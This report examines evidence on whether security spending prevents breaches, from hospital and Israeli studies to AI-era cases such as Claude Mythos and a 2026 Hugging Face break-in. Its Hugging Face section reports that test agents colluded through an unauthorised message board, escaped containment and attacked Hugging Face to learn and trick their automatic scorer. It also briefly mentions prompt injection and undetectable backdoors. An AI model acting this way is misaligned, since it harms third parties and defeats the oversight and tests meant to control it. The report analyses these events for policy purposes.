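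Later research suggests that the effect of security spending depends on the type of tool and the type of hospital. Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021), in *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, found that security investment reduced breaches in hospitals that used relatively little digital technology and increased them in highly digitalised ones. Antivirus and intrusion detection reduced breaches by outsiders. Systems that control who can log in reduced breaches by insiders but were associated with more breaches by outsiders. Highly digitalised hospitals have more connections to defend, which may explain why investment seems less effective there, but they may also be better at detecting breaches.

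Outside healthcare, *Where is IT in Information Security?* (Li, Leung and Yue, 2023) followed 260 listed American companies for eight years and concluded that buying security measures alone may not prevent breaches. Companies also needed to be aware of threats and how to counter them. Gandal and colleagues point out that the study estimated awareness by counting security terms in companies' regulatory filings, but a company can write about security without practising it.

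### A better test, in Israel

Gandal and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate cause from effect. They used a compulsory survey by Israel's statistics bureau, which asked companies with more than ten employees whether they used each of 20 precautions and whether they had handled an attack in the past 12 months. Six precautions were basic:

- a strong password policy;
- prompt software updates;
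- a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone;
- software that detects malware;
- programs that their makers still support;
- encryption of files and email.

At first the survey showed the usual misleading pattern, in which companies with all six precautions were about ten percentage points more likely to have had an incident. To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used security guidance that had led some companies to take precautions before the incidents happened. The Israeli government had published it in June 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents in the survey. Of the 993 companies that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had implemented it fully.

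After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, these 384 companies were 15.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to have all six precautions and about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. If the precautions explain all of the second difference, adopting all six reduces the chance of an incident by 38 percentage points (5.8/15.4). For large companies with high revenue that sell online and use cloud services, the chance would fall from 80% to 42%.

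The weak point is the assumption that precautions explain the whole difference. Companies that followed 140 pages of guidance were probably more alert in other ways too. Each percentage point of the 5.8-point difference that came from something else would reduce the estimated effect of the precautions by 6.5 points. Gandal and colleagues expect an error in the opposite direction, because some companies may have followed the guidance only after an attack, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are.

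The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% margin of error runs from an 81-point reduction to a five-point increase, so the study does not quite rule out that the precautions had no effect. "Handling an attack" also included attempts that failed. Only about a tenth of the companies that had handled an attack reported any harm, too few to test whether precautions reduced harm.

Even if the result is correct, it concerns the precautions companies take, not how much they spend. Two companies can both keep their software up to date, one by paying an expensive contractor and the other by turning on automatic updates.

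### How far this applies to AI

The results should apply best to the ordinary software around an AI model. A server that connects a chatbot to a customer database needs updates and access controls like any other server, and attackers often get in through such software. Gandal and colleagues also cite research in which network misconfigurations visible from outside helped predict which organisations would later report a breach. Internet scans of exposed AI servers are therefore a reasonable warning sign, although they do not record actual attacks.

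More capable AI attackers may have made basic security measures more valuable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that organisations should install updates, control access and keep good logs. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test does not show how much these measures would protect a well-defended company.

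The results apply much less to attacks on the model itself. Two-factor login doesn't stop an attacker from hiding an instruction in an email that an AI agent is supposed to read. Some weaknesses, such as hidden backdoors, have no reliable test, so a company could pay for a test, pass it and still be vulnerable. The hospital data also end in 2013 and the Israeli data in early 2021, before companies widely used AI agents.

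### Was Britain better prepared for Mythos?

IFP argues that the American government was unprepared for the arrival of Claude Mythos in April 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and federal networks, still had no access to the model weeks after its release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that more than 40 companies and organisations were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems, and that CISA was not among them.

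CISA had lost resources, including more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had delayed its access to Mythos. Other agencies' experience suggests that money was not the main obstacle. CAISI, which had a small budget, was reportedly already testing Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using it even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

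Political decisions explain the pattern better. In June, agency technology leaders complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get and use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). CISA received full access at about that time, roughly nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model, but still had no clear guidance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Later that month, parts of the well-funded NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

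CISA's cuts may also have been politically motivated. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) attributes them to President Trump's frustration with a former CISA director, who had called the 2020 election secure. If the White House's attitude to CISA led to both a smaller budget and slower access, the two would appear together even if neither caused the other.

Britain did better at testing and public warning. Its AI Security Institute published test results for Mythos within weeks. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that the institute had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. The government then sent business leaders an open letter about the danger and how to respond, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Long-term funding probably made the comparison possible, because an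 institute cannot build up three years of comparable results in a few weeks.

British companies were not clearly ahead in using Claude Mythos for defence. In mid-April, Anthropic was still promising British banks access "in the next week" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). Later that month, British officials were still negotiating limited access for companies (Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026)). On 22 April, a group convened by the Bank of England declared the financial sector "prepared" (Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)), but this was the sector's own assessment.

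Comparing CISA with the British institute is also unfair, because they do different jobs. CISA defends networks, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does, while the institute's American counterpart is CAISI. Both the institute and CAISI tested Mythos in April. The main visible difference is that Britain published its findings, which requires permission as well as money. The delay set CISA back about two months, and by July it was using Mythos to search federal code for flaws (Paganini (2026), in *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*).

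Britain was therefore better informed about the threat, but none of this evidence shows whether its banks, hospitals and ministries were harder to break into.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows about money

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI spends billions of dollars a year on computing, so it probably did not lack the money to prevent this.

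The independent evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

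The case is good evidence that a rich developer can fail to contain its own agents, but weak evidence about security spending. OpenAI does not publish how much it spends on containment, and it agreed with the investigators to leave the effectiveness of its safeguards out of the investigation. It may have spent too little on isolating the agents, or a great deal on defences that did not work. The incident was also, like the Medicare breach, mainly a safety failure.

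OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. Closer monitoring might therefore have revealed the problem about two months before the break-in, but someone would have had to review the agents' activity and act on it.

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. All these companies have large budgets, but they also run the most capable agents in the greatest numbers, so their security teams have more to contain.

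### Which spending has evidence behind it?

Some of the money spent on preventing attacks may be better spent on catching criminals. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) summarises two studies of cybercrime by Anderson and colleagues. The first found that people spent about ten times as much on protecting themselves from typical online fraud as the fraud cost them directly. The second, in 2019, concluded that society should spend less on prevention and more on response and law enforcement.

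Cross-country evidence gives some support to the idea that higher spending makes deployed systems more secure. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang compared 106 countries and found that enforcing the international Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks that flood websites with traffic by at least 11.8%. But the study measured law enforcement rather than security budgets, and police can do little about a foreign intelligence service that steals model weights.

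Planning also seems to make security spending more effective. The security company Kroll (2014), which helped supply the data for another hospital study by Kwon and Johnson, reports that complying with regulations improved protection mainly at the worst hospitals. It also reports that hospitals that regularly updated a security plan got far more from their investments.

| Kind of spending | Evidence that it works | Relevance to AI |
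|---|---|---|
| Basic controls, such as updates and two-factor login | Moderate, from the Israeli survey | High for servers and accounts, low for prompt injection |
| Tools bought before a breach | Moderate, from American hospitals | High for the same ordinary software |
| More tools without staff to use them | None, and possibly harmful | Probably similar for agent monitoring |
| Regular security planning | Limited, from American hospitals | Probably high, but untested |
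| Law enforcement | Moderate for one kind of attack | Low against foreign states |
| Independent testing of models | Testers find real flaws, but the effect on breaches is unmeasured | High |
| Filters and other defences made for AI | Laboratory tests only | High, but unproven in use |
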